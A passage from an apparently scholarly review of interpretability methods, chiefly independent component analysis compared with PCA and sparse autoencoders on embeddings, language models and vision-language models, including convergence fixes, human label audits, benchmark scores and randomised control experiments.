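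The word2vec row is close to a control with random directions. Word2vec's training objective depends only on inner products between vectors, which don't change when we rotate the whole space, so its coordinates are more or less arbitrary. People still found the intruder 31 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, apparently because four words from the end of an arbitrary direction are often a little alike. It is therefore fairer to compare ICA with that 31 percent than with chance, and ICA's lead over it is real but not enormous.

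We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that people always find the intruder when the words have something in common and otherwise guess. By that estimate, about 27 percent of the ICA lists and 14 percent of the word2vec lists were readable. Most ICA components seem to be readable at one end only. On about 360 of the 512 components, the words for which that component was the strongest lay mainly on one side. Musil and Mareček suspect that the other components are mostly noise. If no component is readable at both ends, 27 percent of the lists corresponds to a little over half of the components.

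We would expect one-sidedness from features that are either absent or present to some positive degree. Musil and Mareček found that multiplying two such components can pick out words that combine their meanings. In embeddings trained on fiction, one component was high for words about sounds and another for words about animals, and the words with the highest product of the two included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

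A component can be readable without being useful, though. One component in the news embeddings grouped the surnames of famous people called David, and others grouped basketball scores and percentages. These patterns are real features of the corpus and easy to name, but nobody would list them as basic concepts.

### Whether the same components come back

FastICA starts from random directions, so two runs on the same embeddings can give different components. Musil and Mareček compared two runs and found that a large proportion of components had one clear counterpart in the other run. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, measured this consistency by running ICA ten times on 300-dimensional embeddings in each of three languages and grouping the resulting components into 300 clusters per language. They scored each cluster by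 the average absolute correlation between its members, minus their average absolute correlation with components outside it. A cluster of components that were identical in every run would score close to 1.

Of the 300 clusters in each language, only 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese scored above 0.8. So only 21 to 39 percent of the components were highly reproducible, even with the data held fixed. Many of the rest may be noise that FastICA returned to reach the requested number of components. The striking examples in papers on ICA probably come mostly from the reproducible components.

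Li and colleagues matched the reproducible components across the three languages and found 47 groups, 26 of which included all three. The groups covered topics such as fishing, religion, film and the army. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched components were similar enough. The raters agreed with one another 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent expected by chance, giving a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36. Li and colleagues interpret this as fair agreement between the components and human judgement, but kappa measures only how much the raters agreed with one another, not how many of the matches they accepted.

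They also tried BERT, and ICA did not converge. They blame the small amount of text they had in all three languages.

### Getting FastICA to run on language models

Failure to converge was a more general problem on language models. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard FastICA program as a baseline for their sparse autoencoders. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that such programs made ICA look worse than it is. They applied their own version, which runs on graphics processors, to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream activations per layer from a public set of 10,000 documents. They also fitted ICA to the models' token embeddings.

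In plain FastICA, massive activations distort the mean and the whitening. The algorithm also normally counts as finished only when every direction has stopped moving, so a few directions that move slowly or swing back and forth can keep a whole layer from passing. If Liu and Han's threshold is defined in the usual way, no direction may turn by more than about 0.8 degrees in a step.

Liu and Han made three changes:

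- They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening, so that every activation has length 1.
- If some directions are still moving when the iterations run out, they accept the layer anyway as long as 95 percent of the directions have settled. They mark the rest as unstable.
- If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The first change directly reduces the effect of massive activations. In the earlier example, where one activation in 100 is very long, it cuts the long activations' share of the variance from 96 percent to about 1 percent. But it also discards the lengths of all the activations, and a strong feature now makes every other feature on the same token look weaker.

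The third change has a less obvious drawback. When FastICA has to return fewer components than there are dimensions, it usually keeps only the leading principal components before the search. A layer that Liu and Han fitted with half as many components as dimensions then loses the half of its principal directions with the least variance.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with all 768 components, under the strict rule and with the 95 percent rule as a fallback.

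| Activations per layer | Raw, strict | Length 1, strict | Raw, with fallback | Length 1, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, Liu and Han raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and needed 21.5 percent fewer iterations in total. Some of the gain comes from a more lenient rule, which lets up to 38 of the 768 directions keep changing. Rescaling alone raised the count from 2 to 8, but it made no difference with 100,000 activations, which suggests that the counts depend a good deal on luck.

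FastICA can converge on directions that reflect only the sample. This could have happened in the first row, where 9 layers passed the convergence test with just 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions. Liu and Han report no refit on new documents to rule that out.

The downloadable fits have changed since the labels were published. A later ICA Lens release for Gemma 2 2B has all 2,304 components at every layer, with exactly 50 iterations per layer and no halving. Component numbers are specific to each fit, so the paper's numbers can't be used to check its labels against this release. Stopping early may not make the components much harder to interpret. When Yamagiwa and colleagues cut their fit from 10,000 iterations to 100, the intruder score fell from 1.55 to 1.42, still well above PCA's.

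### The kurtosis of fitted directions

Liu and Han projected the same million rescaled activations onto random directions, the directions of public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the directions found by ICA, then compared the excess kurtosis at each layer. The projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian. In all three models, the SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest.

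ICA's lead is expected, since FastICA picks its directions for being non-Gaussian. The comparison also favours ICA because Liu and Han measured it on its projection vectors, which exclude the other components, but measured the SAEs on their decoder directions, which pick up every overlapping feature and so look more Gaussian. The strengths that an SAE computes are mostly exactly zero, so they would have a much higher kurtosis.

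The gap between SAE directions and random ones is the more informative result. SAE training favours sparse features but doesn't measure the kurtosis of a projection, yet SAE directions are non-Gaussian even by this unfavourable measure. This supports the assumption behind projection pursuit that features affect the shape of the data's distribution, though it doesn't show that every non-Gaussian direction is a feature.

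### How much text a component needs

Liu and Han also asked how much of the preceding text a component depends on. They call their measure the *effective receptive field* (ERF), and it works as follows:

1. Find the token where the component has its largest value, positive or negative, and collect all the tokens where it has the same sign and at least half that size. There are usually about 20.
2. For each of these, run the model again on the token alone, then on the token with one token before it, and so on up to 11 tokens.
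3. Note the shortest text at which the component is again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign.
4. Average these lengths over all the collected tokens.

An ERF of 1 means that the token alone is enough. The table gives some of the components that Liu and Han labelled.

| Model and layer | Label | ERF | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | The word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
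| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | Scientific research, citation | 2.0 | 33 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | Gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | Reference to a spokesperson | 5.3 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Reference back to one of two recent alternatives | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Repetition with an increasing number | 9.2 | 35 |

Across all components, the rank correlation between ERF and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50, depending on the model. The most non-Gaussian directions therefore tend to detect single tokens or short phrases, and those that depend on a wider context tend to be closer to Gaussian. The last row of the table shows plenty of exceptions.

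If we rank directions by kurtosis to decide which to look at first, the top of the list will be full of components for words like "after", "any" and "very". These tell us little that we couldn't learn from the input, but they are easy to label because their examples all contain the same word. Liu and Han suggest that this is why Cunningham and colleagues found better autointerpretability scores for SAE features with higher kurtosis. A high score may therefore partly reflect how local a feature is.

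Early layers consist mostly of components that need only one token. Deeper layers have more components that need context, though single-token detectors never disappear. The components with the longest reach, including those that 11 tokens could not reactivate, are often most common in the middle layers. This could be partly an artefact, because a token given to the model on its own is first in the text, where massive activations occur, and these are largest in the middle of the network. The token's activation may then be nothing like its activation in the original document, even if the component depends on that token alone. Putting a start token in front would avoid this, but Liu and Han don't mention doing so. ICA Lens' list of open problems, *Future projects*, includes testing how robust the measure is.

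### An audit of 150 components

For the main test of readability, Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model, leaving out those that had not converged. An expert annotator labelled the side of each component that had the strongest example, using an interactive explorer that showed the top examples in context and could run new sentences through the model. For each label, the annotator wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it fitted.

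For example, one test sentence for the component labelled "gaming language" says that if the tank does not kite during the second phase, the healers get overwhelmed by the damage. At the word "by", the component scored 16.4, the strongest of all 768 components. The control sentence has the same structure but says that if a manager does not delegate, a team gets overwhelmed by the workload. There the component scored −0.3 at "by" and ranked 471st. The word is the same in both sentences, so the component must be responding to what came before it.

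Here is how the labels turned out:

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences, and judged 121 supported and the other 6 partly supported. The check also narrowed many labels. For example, "Scientific research, citation" became the full stop at the end of a title in a reference list.

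These results are good, especially the sentence tests. The tests use text left out of the fit, so a component that merely pointed at one odd activation in the sample would be unlikely to pass. Most earlier work relied only on reading top examples, which does not guard against such components.

Of the 143 components with a recorded type, 98 had labels for single words, short phrases or surface forms such as the letter Z. Another 20 had labels for sentence-level patterns, and 25 for broader things, such as immigration policy, cryptography or a position near the start of a document. Some labels were both complex and precise, like the one for a Gemma component, "referring back to one of two alternatives".

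A combination of components can reveal more than any single one. Liu and Han followed the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small in a paragraph that used it for both a financial bank and a river bank. At the embedding, all four uses had the same strongest components. In later layers, a use after "sitting on the grassy" had strong components for water and body movement, and one after "Maya stopped at the" had components for finance. The last use also meant a river bank, but the words that made this clear came after it, and its strongest components were still partly financial. No single component stood for "river bank", so a reader who looked at one direction at a time would have missed the distinction.

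The audit's main weakness is that it has no baseline. All 150 labels, listed in the appendices, are for ICA components. Liu and Han found that ICA did better than PCA on automatic benchmarks, but nobody labelled principal components, random directions or SAE features by the same procedure. An 85 percent rate of high-confidence labels would mean much less if a patient expert using the same explorer could get 60 percent from random directions. The word2vec result suggests that the rate for arbitrary directions would not be zero.

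The full list of labels allows a partial check, because it includes each component's excess kurtosis and a few components are nearly Gaussian. Ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. Only one of those has a high-confidence label, and six are unclear. Of the other 140, 126 have high-confidence labels. So the procedure doesn't give every component a confident label, and within ICA the components closest to Gaussian are the hardest to interpret.

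That is encouraging for projection pursuit, but ten components are very few, and the explorer displayed each component's kurtosis, so the annotator could have given up sooner on the ones with low values. Above the threshold, kurtosis is a poor guide to whether a component is interpretable. Two of the unclear components have values of 11 and 75, and one with a low-confidence label has 184.

There were also very few raters, and they didn't work blind. The second auditor wrote the test sentences for each label with that label in mind. This can show that a label is roughly right, but not whether a second person would have come up with the same one. It also gives little evidence of how much the label leaves out, since the controls were sentences that someone expected to fail. A stricter test would have been to give the auditor several labels, only one of them correct, and ask which fitted the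 component's behaviour on random text.

### Components for image regions

The newest work in this line uses annotated images instead of a human reader to interpret directions. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) studies three vision-language models, which turn an image into a few hundred vectors, one for each small region, and process them in the same layers as text. Kitano and colleagues fed each model 740 photographs without text and ran FastICA on the residual stream at every layer, with the number of components set to 740.

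They then looked at the 100 regions with the highest scores on each component. They called a component object-selective if most of these regions showed the same kind of object, and position-selective if they lay in nearly the same place in their images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they found components for broccoli, zebras, the upper left or lower right of the image, and black regions. Position has no obvious word, so methods that translate activations into vocabulary would tend to miss it. Position-selective components became more common in Qwen's deeper layers and stayed rarer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

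Fixing the criteria in advance keeps researchers from persuading themselves that a label fits. But the criterion for objects doesn't require the 100 regions to come from different photographs, and each photograph supplies at least about 250. A component that responded to just one photograph, with a zebra filling most of it, would count as object-selective. There were as many components as photographs, so FastICA could in principle have given every photograph its own component. The examples that Kitano and colleagues show do come from several images, but the overall percentages could include some single-photograph components. Counting each photograph only once would show whether they do.

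Kitano and colleagues include no principal components or random directions either. They repeated the Qwen fit, with 74 components, from five random starts. Individual components changed between fits, but the proportions of object-selective and position-selective components at each layer stayed about the same.

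## Scored comparisons of PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han's human labels covered only ICA components, so they can't be used to compare ICA with PCA or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Several groups have compared the methods with automatic scores, which are practical to compute for hundreds of directions. ICA usually scores higher than PCA. Whether it scores higher than SAEs depends on the test, and partly on differences between the methods that have little to do with the quality of their directions.

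### Autointerpretability scores on Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions per method at each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. They compared SAE features with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. Each SAE had twice as many directions as the stream has dimensions. GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from five 64-token fragments, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the direction's activity on ten new fragments, five chosen for high activity and five at random.

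SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA was the best of the alternatives and roughly matched the SAE at layer 4. In the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage, though the scoring may have missed a real difference between the methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people often understand late features best by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

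ICA converged slowly, so it was run on less data than the other methods, about 4 million activations compared with 5 to 50 million for the SAEs. Four million is still a decent sample in 512 dimensions, where a single activation can add only about 0.07 to a direction's excess kurtosis. ICA is more likely to have been hurt by the convergence problems that Liu and Han later found in standard FastICA programs.

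The choice of directions may have favored PCA. A pilot study from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, scored the first directions in each list, which for PCA are those with the most variance. In an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons. Neither PCA nor ICA beat the neurons on average in that layer. If the main study also took the first 150 components, its PCA average is higher than the average for the full set.

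The pilot also exposed a weakness in the score. Some coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. A description like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" gets a high correlation because it distinguishes such passages from random ones, even if it doesn't help predict activations on individual tokens. The pilot's SAE features did no better than the stream's coordinates on this combined score, but they did better when the researchers scored the two kinds of fragment separately. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their main comparison using only random fragments, all the scores fell, but the SAEs kept their lead, especially in early layers.

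### Kurtosis as a predictor of the score

Cunningham and colleagues also looked for properties of an SAE feature's activity that correlate with its score. In the October 2023 version of their paper, the text gives correlations of 0.19 with skewness and 0.24 with kurtosis, but the table gives 0.20 and 0.15. The table's correlation with variance is only 0.02.

Even at the higher figure, kurtosis accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in scores, while variance accounts for practically none. The true link between kurtosis and scores could be stronger, because the test covered only SAE features, which training has already pushed towards heavy tails. But the link could also be less useful than it looks if high kurtosis mostly marks single-token features, as Liu and Han suspect.

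By the central limit theorem, interference from many other active features adds up to something close to Gaussian, so a feature stands out by its heavy tail. Cunningham and colleagues think this is why ICA did best among the alternatives. According to the dilution calculation for superposition, finding features by their heavy tails should work much better for rare, strong features than for common, weak ones.

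### Patching features and principal components

For a test of effects on the output, Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with PCA on a simple task. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to a store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Bob". The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and save the strength of every feature at every token.
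2. Run it on the original sentence, replacing the strengths of some features at one layer with the saved values.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions still are from those for the Vanessa version, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

For each method, an algorithm chose the order in which to replace features. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAE features reached a given divergence with fewer replacements and smaller changes to the activation than principal components did. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the penalty seems to matter.

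SAEs can't bring the divergence to zero because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly. Replacing all the PCA components does bring it to zero, but trivially, because that replaces the whole activation. The test did not include ICA, so it doesn't show whether its non-Gaussian directions would also have needed fewer replacements than PCA.

### Factual recall in Gemma 2

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) did include ICA in a test of this kind. They used the MLP activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on short factual prompts, such as one asking for a region's official language. For each fact, they selected the directions whose activity exceeded 30 percent of the maximum and set them to zero. They then rebuilt the activation and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They also computed an interpretability score from a language model's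 descriptions.

On the 9B model, removing SAE features cut the probability by about 78 percent, and the features' interpretability scores averaged about 0.64. The cut was about 1.3 times as large as with ICA, the strongest alternative, and the average score was about twice as high, which implies roughly 60 percent and 0.32 for ICA. The table gives the SAE's lead over each alternative as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

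| Measure and model | Lead over PCA | Lead over ICA | Lead over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability, 2B | 0.70 | 0.38 | 2.94 |
| Fall in probability, 9B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 3.81 |
| Interpretability, 2B | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.64 |

ICA scored closer to the SAE than PCA did on all three. The order is plausible, but the size of the gaps is hard to trust, partly because the baselines can't have been exactly as described. Chen and colleagues specify four times as many ICA components as dimensions, which standard FastICA can't return, and the same number of mutually perpendicular random directions, which is impossible.

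Liu and Han also state that PCA and ICA had as much data as the SAEs. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and they say each one was trained on at least 4 billion tokens. For one layer of the smaller model, that would be about 150 terabytes of activations. FastICA goes through all its data at every step, so it seems unlikely that they fitted it to that much.

The fall in probability includes any error in rebuilding the activation as well as the effect of removing features, because Chen and colleagues compare the model's original prediction with its prediction from the rebuilt activation. SAEs always introduce such error, but a complete set of independent components introduces none. The number of removed directions can also vary between methods because of the 30 percent threshold. Principal components keep their original scales, so the threshold will mostly select the few with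 the largest variance, whereas ICA's scores all have the same variance.

Each feature's interpretability score is based on only six predictions, so a useless description would typically score between about −0.45 and 0.45. This noise matters less for an average over thousands of features than for a single feature's score.

### An image network

There is less evidence from image networks. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested PCA, ICA, an SAE and K-means clustering, among other methods, on an early layer of a ResNet50 with 256 neurons. For each direction, they took the five images that activated it most and used another network to measure how similar those images were to each other. In early layers, this kind of similarity predicted people's choices moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.71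 (chance is 0.5).

K-means had the highest average score, −0.0159 in arbitrary units, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. PCA and ICA both scored below K-means, but Klindt and colleagues show their scores only as box plots, without averages or a test of the difference between the two methods. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether ICA beats PCA.

The measure probably favours clustering too. K-means groups images whose whole activation vectors point in similar directions, so each cluster's top five images are likely to look alike, whereas two images that score highly on a single direction can differ in every other way. K-means clusters also beat neurons in untrained copies of the network, so some of their advantage doesn't depend on what the network learned.

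### Sparse probing

Liu and Han's comparison is the most informative one for PCA and ICA. They used two tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. *Sparse probing* measures how well a few directions can identify a class of text, such as news articles about world affairs:

1. Run the language model on articles from that class and from other classes, and collect the activations at one layer.
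2. Compute the scores of each activation on all of a method's directions, and average them over the tokens in each article.
3. Rank the directions by how well their averages separate the two groups in the training set, and keep the top $k$.
4. Train a linear classifier on those $k$ directions and measure its accuracy on new articles.

SAE strengths are never negative, while PCA and ICA scores can have either sign. Liu and Han therefore split each component's score $s$ into $\max(s, 0)$ and $\max(-s, 0)$, and let the classifier select each half independently.

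What makes this a clean comparison is that PCA and ICA span the same space when both keep all their components. Let the columns of $V$ be the principal directions and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contain their variances. ICA's scores are then

$$s = Q\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\,V^\top (x - \mu)$$

where $Q$ is the orthogonal matrix that FastICA finds. A linear classifier with access to all the signed scores could undo $Q$, so it would do equally well with either method. With only a few scores, the choice of axes matters a great deal.

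Suppose a class differs from the others along a single direction in a whitened space of 768 dimensions. If that direction is one of the axes, one score captures the whole difference. After a random rotation, the best single axis would capture about 1.4 percent of the direction's squared length, and the best 50 axes together would capture about a third.

ICA consistently beat PCA in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The results are averaged over two layers per model and eight datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, programming languages, news topics and the languages of parliamentary debates. ICA also beat ITDA, which builds a dictionary with less compute than training an SAE takes, and came close to the public SAEs.

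Liu and Han plot these results as curves. For a sense of scale, the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, gives the accuracy of one public SAE. That SAE has 16,384 features and is for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a layer that Liu and Han also used.

| Directions used | SAE features | Model's own coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 65% |
| 2 | 81% | 72% |
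| 5 | 88% | 78% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |
| 20 | 93% | 88% |
| 50 | 95% | 92% |
| All | 96% | 95% |

The coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, but 50 of them score only 3 points below 50 SAE features. Almost any method will therefore score close to an SAE at $k = 50$. Results for one to ten directions better show which method has found good axes.

ICA's lead over PCA is the best evidence so far that non-Gaussian directions are more useful than high-variance ones for picking out properties of a text. The test may exaggerate this lead if it ranks directions by the plain difference between averages, because that favours principal components with large variances, even when the two groups overlap heavily on them. ICA's scores all have variance 1 before the split. Repeating the test with whitened principal components would remove this bias and leave $Q$ as the only difference between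 the methods.

### Removing a few directions

The other SAEBench test, *targeted probe perturbation*, measures whether removing some directions affects one class and leaves the others alone:

1. Train a separate classifier for each class.
2. Choose the $N$ directions most associated with the target class.
3. Set their scores to zero and rebuild the activation.
4. Measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. The test score is the target classifier's loss minus the average loss of the others.

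Liu and Han found that ICA beat the public SAEs in all three models when $N$ was small or moderate. With larger $N$, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. Neuronpedia's figures for the Gemma SAE show that it is a weak baseline when $N$ is small.

| Features removed | Target's loss of accuracy | Others' loss of accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
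| 50 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Removing ten SAE features hardly affects the target class. A dictionary of 16,384 features probably divides a profession or a product category among dozens of narrow features, so the classifier can rely on the ones that remain. ICA has far fewer components, so each has to represent more of the activation. Some of ICA's advantage at small $N$ may therefore come from removing more of the activation rather than from having better directions.

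Comparisons at large $N$ are unfair to ICA for the same reason. ICA finds at most 768 components in GPT-2 Small, or 1,536 halves, so removing 500 halves removes about a third of them. In the Gemma SAE, 500 features are 3 percent of the dictionary.

It would be fairer to compare the methods at an equal loss of accuracy for the other classes. The SAE can lower the target's accuracy by 0.41 while lowering the others' by only 0.02, which is very selective. Such a comparison would show whether ICA can lower the target's accuracy as much with the same effect on the others. Liu and Han plot both losses, but against $N$ rather than against each other. They also warn against relying on this test alone, because its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

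This test did not include PCA, so the evidence here that ICA beats PCA comes from probing alone. Barez and colleagues summarise Liu and Han's work as showing that ICA can perform comparably to SAEs, which is fair for probing. But Liu and Han did not repeat the autointerpretability test that ICA lost in 2023, so we don't know how much their improved FastICA would have changed that result.

### Nearest autoencoder directions

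ICA and SAEs could score similarly because they find the same directions or different ones that are equally useful. To find out, Liu and Han took each ICA component's direction in activation space and found the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine to it. Most components had a moderate match. The table shows the components with the lowest, median and highest match among the 50 they had labelled by hand in each model. The last column gives the rank of the matching SAE feature on the token where the ICA component was strongest.

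| Model | ICA component's label | Cosine | SAE feature's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Water, removed | 0.10 | Inactive |
| GPT-2 Small | After | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "71" in a contract number | 0.09 | Inactive |
| Gemma 2 2B | Accusation of bad behaviour | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Female-centred narrative | 0.73 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | A certain name | 0.08 | Inactive |
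| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Study protocol | 0.42 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Either/or, whether/or | 0.68 | 3 |

The three lowest matches are no better than chance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a component would have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. In GPT-2 Small, which has fewer dimensions and a dictionary of roughly 30,000 features, the cosine would be about 0.15. Two of the three components also had low-confidence labels and an excess kurtosis of 1 or less, so they may be noise. The third, the water component, seems less likely to be noise because it had a high-confidence label that a second expert supported.

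The median matches are far above chance, but a cosine of 0.44 is still an angle of 64 degrees. Two directions this far apart can still reflect the same property. An ICA component's direction in activation space is the average of the centred activations weighted by the component's score, so it includes whatever tends to accompany the property, which an SAE can represent with separate directions. For the "after" component, the matching SAE feature was the most active in the whole dictionary on the same token, which is better evidence of agreement than the cosine.

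Liu and Han also used the matches to check existing SAE labels. Neuronpedia had labelled the SAE feature matched to Gemma's "female-centred narrative" component as positive affirmations and encouragement. The feature scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese. It scored 77 when they changed the woman to a man, and about 41 on a sentence about a man who loves cars, football and video games. They conclude that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement. But changing the hobbies lowered the score more than changing the sex did, so their label may also need refining.

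SAE and ICA scores also vary differently along a sentence. In GPT-2 Small, on a sentence about a trip to the bank, the strongest SAE features mostly peaked at a single token or a short span, while some ICA components stayed high across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This is only one example sentence, and part of the contrast arises because the SAE has a threshold that sets weak activity to exactly zero, while ICA's projections have no threshold.

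### Dictionary size, thresholds and training data

The comparison between ICA and SAEs therefore reflects several things besides the choice of directions. The extra directions in an SAE let it capture more of what the activations contain, but they don't seem to explain its higher autointerpretability scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAEs with only half as many directions as the activations have dimensions produced features that were, on average, about as interpretable as those of larger SAEs.

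Size may matter more in probing, where a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a direction that fits a given class. Liu and Han tested this at layer 12 of Gemma with Matryoshka SAEs, whose training makes the first part of the dictionary usable on its own. These SAEs scored below ICA when restricted to smaller dictionaries. ICA therefore seems to perform well for the number of directions it uses, at least for identifying broad classes. The result might not hold for an ordinary SAE trained at the smaller size, since the first part of a Matryoshka dictionary tends to hold its most general features.

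The threshold could also give SAEs an unfair advantage, because it removes the weak interference that makes a projection noisy. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by keeping only the strongest PCA and ICA components for each activation, matching the SAE's average number of active features. This closed only a small part of the gap. In the pilot, SAE directions in the MLP layer still scored higher than neurons and random directions after the researchers removed the learned offset that produces the threshold.

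In the newer work, Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer, thousands of times fewer than the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on. A feature present on one token in a million would appear about once in ICA's data and at least 4,000 times in the SAEs'. ICA's probing results are more impressive given this smaller dataset. However, the benchmark covers professions, languages and news topics, which are common, so it barely tests the rare features for which extra data should matter most.

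None of these studies held the data, the number of directions and the number of active directions per token all equal. A study could do so by training an SAE on the same million rescaled activations, with as many directions as dimensions, and keeping the same number of active directions per token for both methods. It could also include whitened PCA, with the same data and number of directions.

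## Control experiments on what the scores show

Giving every method the same data and the same number of directions would make comparisons between them fairer, but it wouldn't show that any of them had found directions the network uses. An activation contains a lot of information about the input text, so a person can label a direction that tracks some property of that text even if no later layer uses that direction.

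A control experiment replaces one ingredient with something random and repeats the whole procedure. If the score hardly changes, it can't be evidence that the ingredient mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets this up as a hypothesis test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that appeared to find activity in a dead fish. The analyst applies the method to the real network and to $B$ randomised ones, counts the $m$ randomised networks that score at least as well as the real one, and computes

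$$p = \frac{m + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 19 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A low p-value suggests that the result depends on what the network learned, but not that the network uses any particular direction.

### Autoencoders with random parts

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the feature strengths, and the decoder holds the feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues, whose simulations showed SAEs missing most of the known features, also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one of these parts wholly or partly random:

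- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 (37 degrees) of its random starting point.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the vectors that the encoder projects activations onto are random. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

They report that these baselines score about the same as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). To test interpretability, they had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to judge which of 100 passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. To test causal editing, they replaced some of one city's feature strengths with another city's. A good edit changes, for example, the country the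 model names for the city but not the language.

Of the three numbers, the probing figure is for the frozen decoder baseline, and the other two are for the soft-frozen decoder baseline. The table gives results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, with 160 active features.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
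| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Saying that the baselines "match" the fully trained SAEs therefore overstates the result. Across three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained version did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-feature probing and causal editing, even with only three training runs of each. Some of the close editing scores are also little evidence that the baselines edit as well as trained SAEs. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, but an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing one attribute with success at leaving the others alone.

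Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. In their view, good scores may be necessary but aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They argue that among tens of thousands of features, some will align with any given concept by chance.

They also calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction. This is correct but a little misleading, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that starting point ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can still learn quite a lot. Better evidence for their conclusion is that when they tightened the limit to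 0.95, which lowers the possible cosine to a perpendicular feature from 0.6 to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

### Encoder scores and decoder scores

Freezing the decoder is also a weak control for readability, because interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it was still trained in both decoder baselines.

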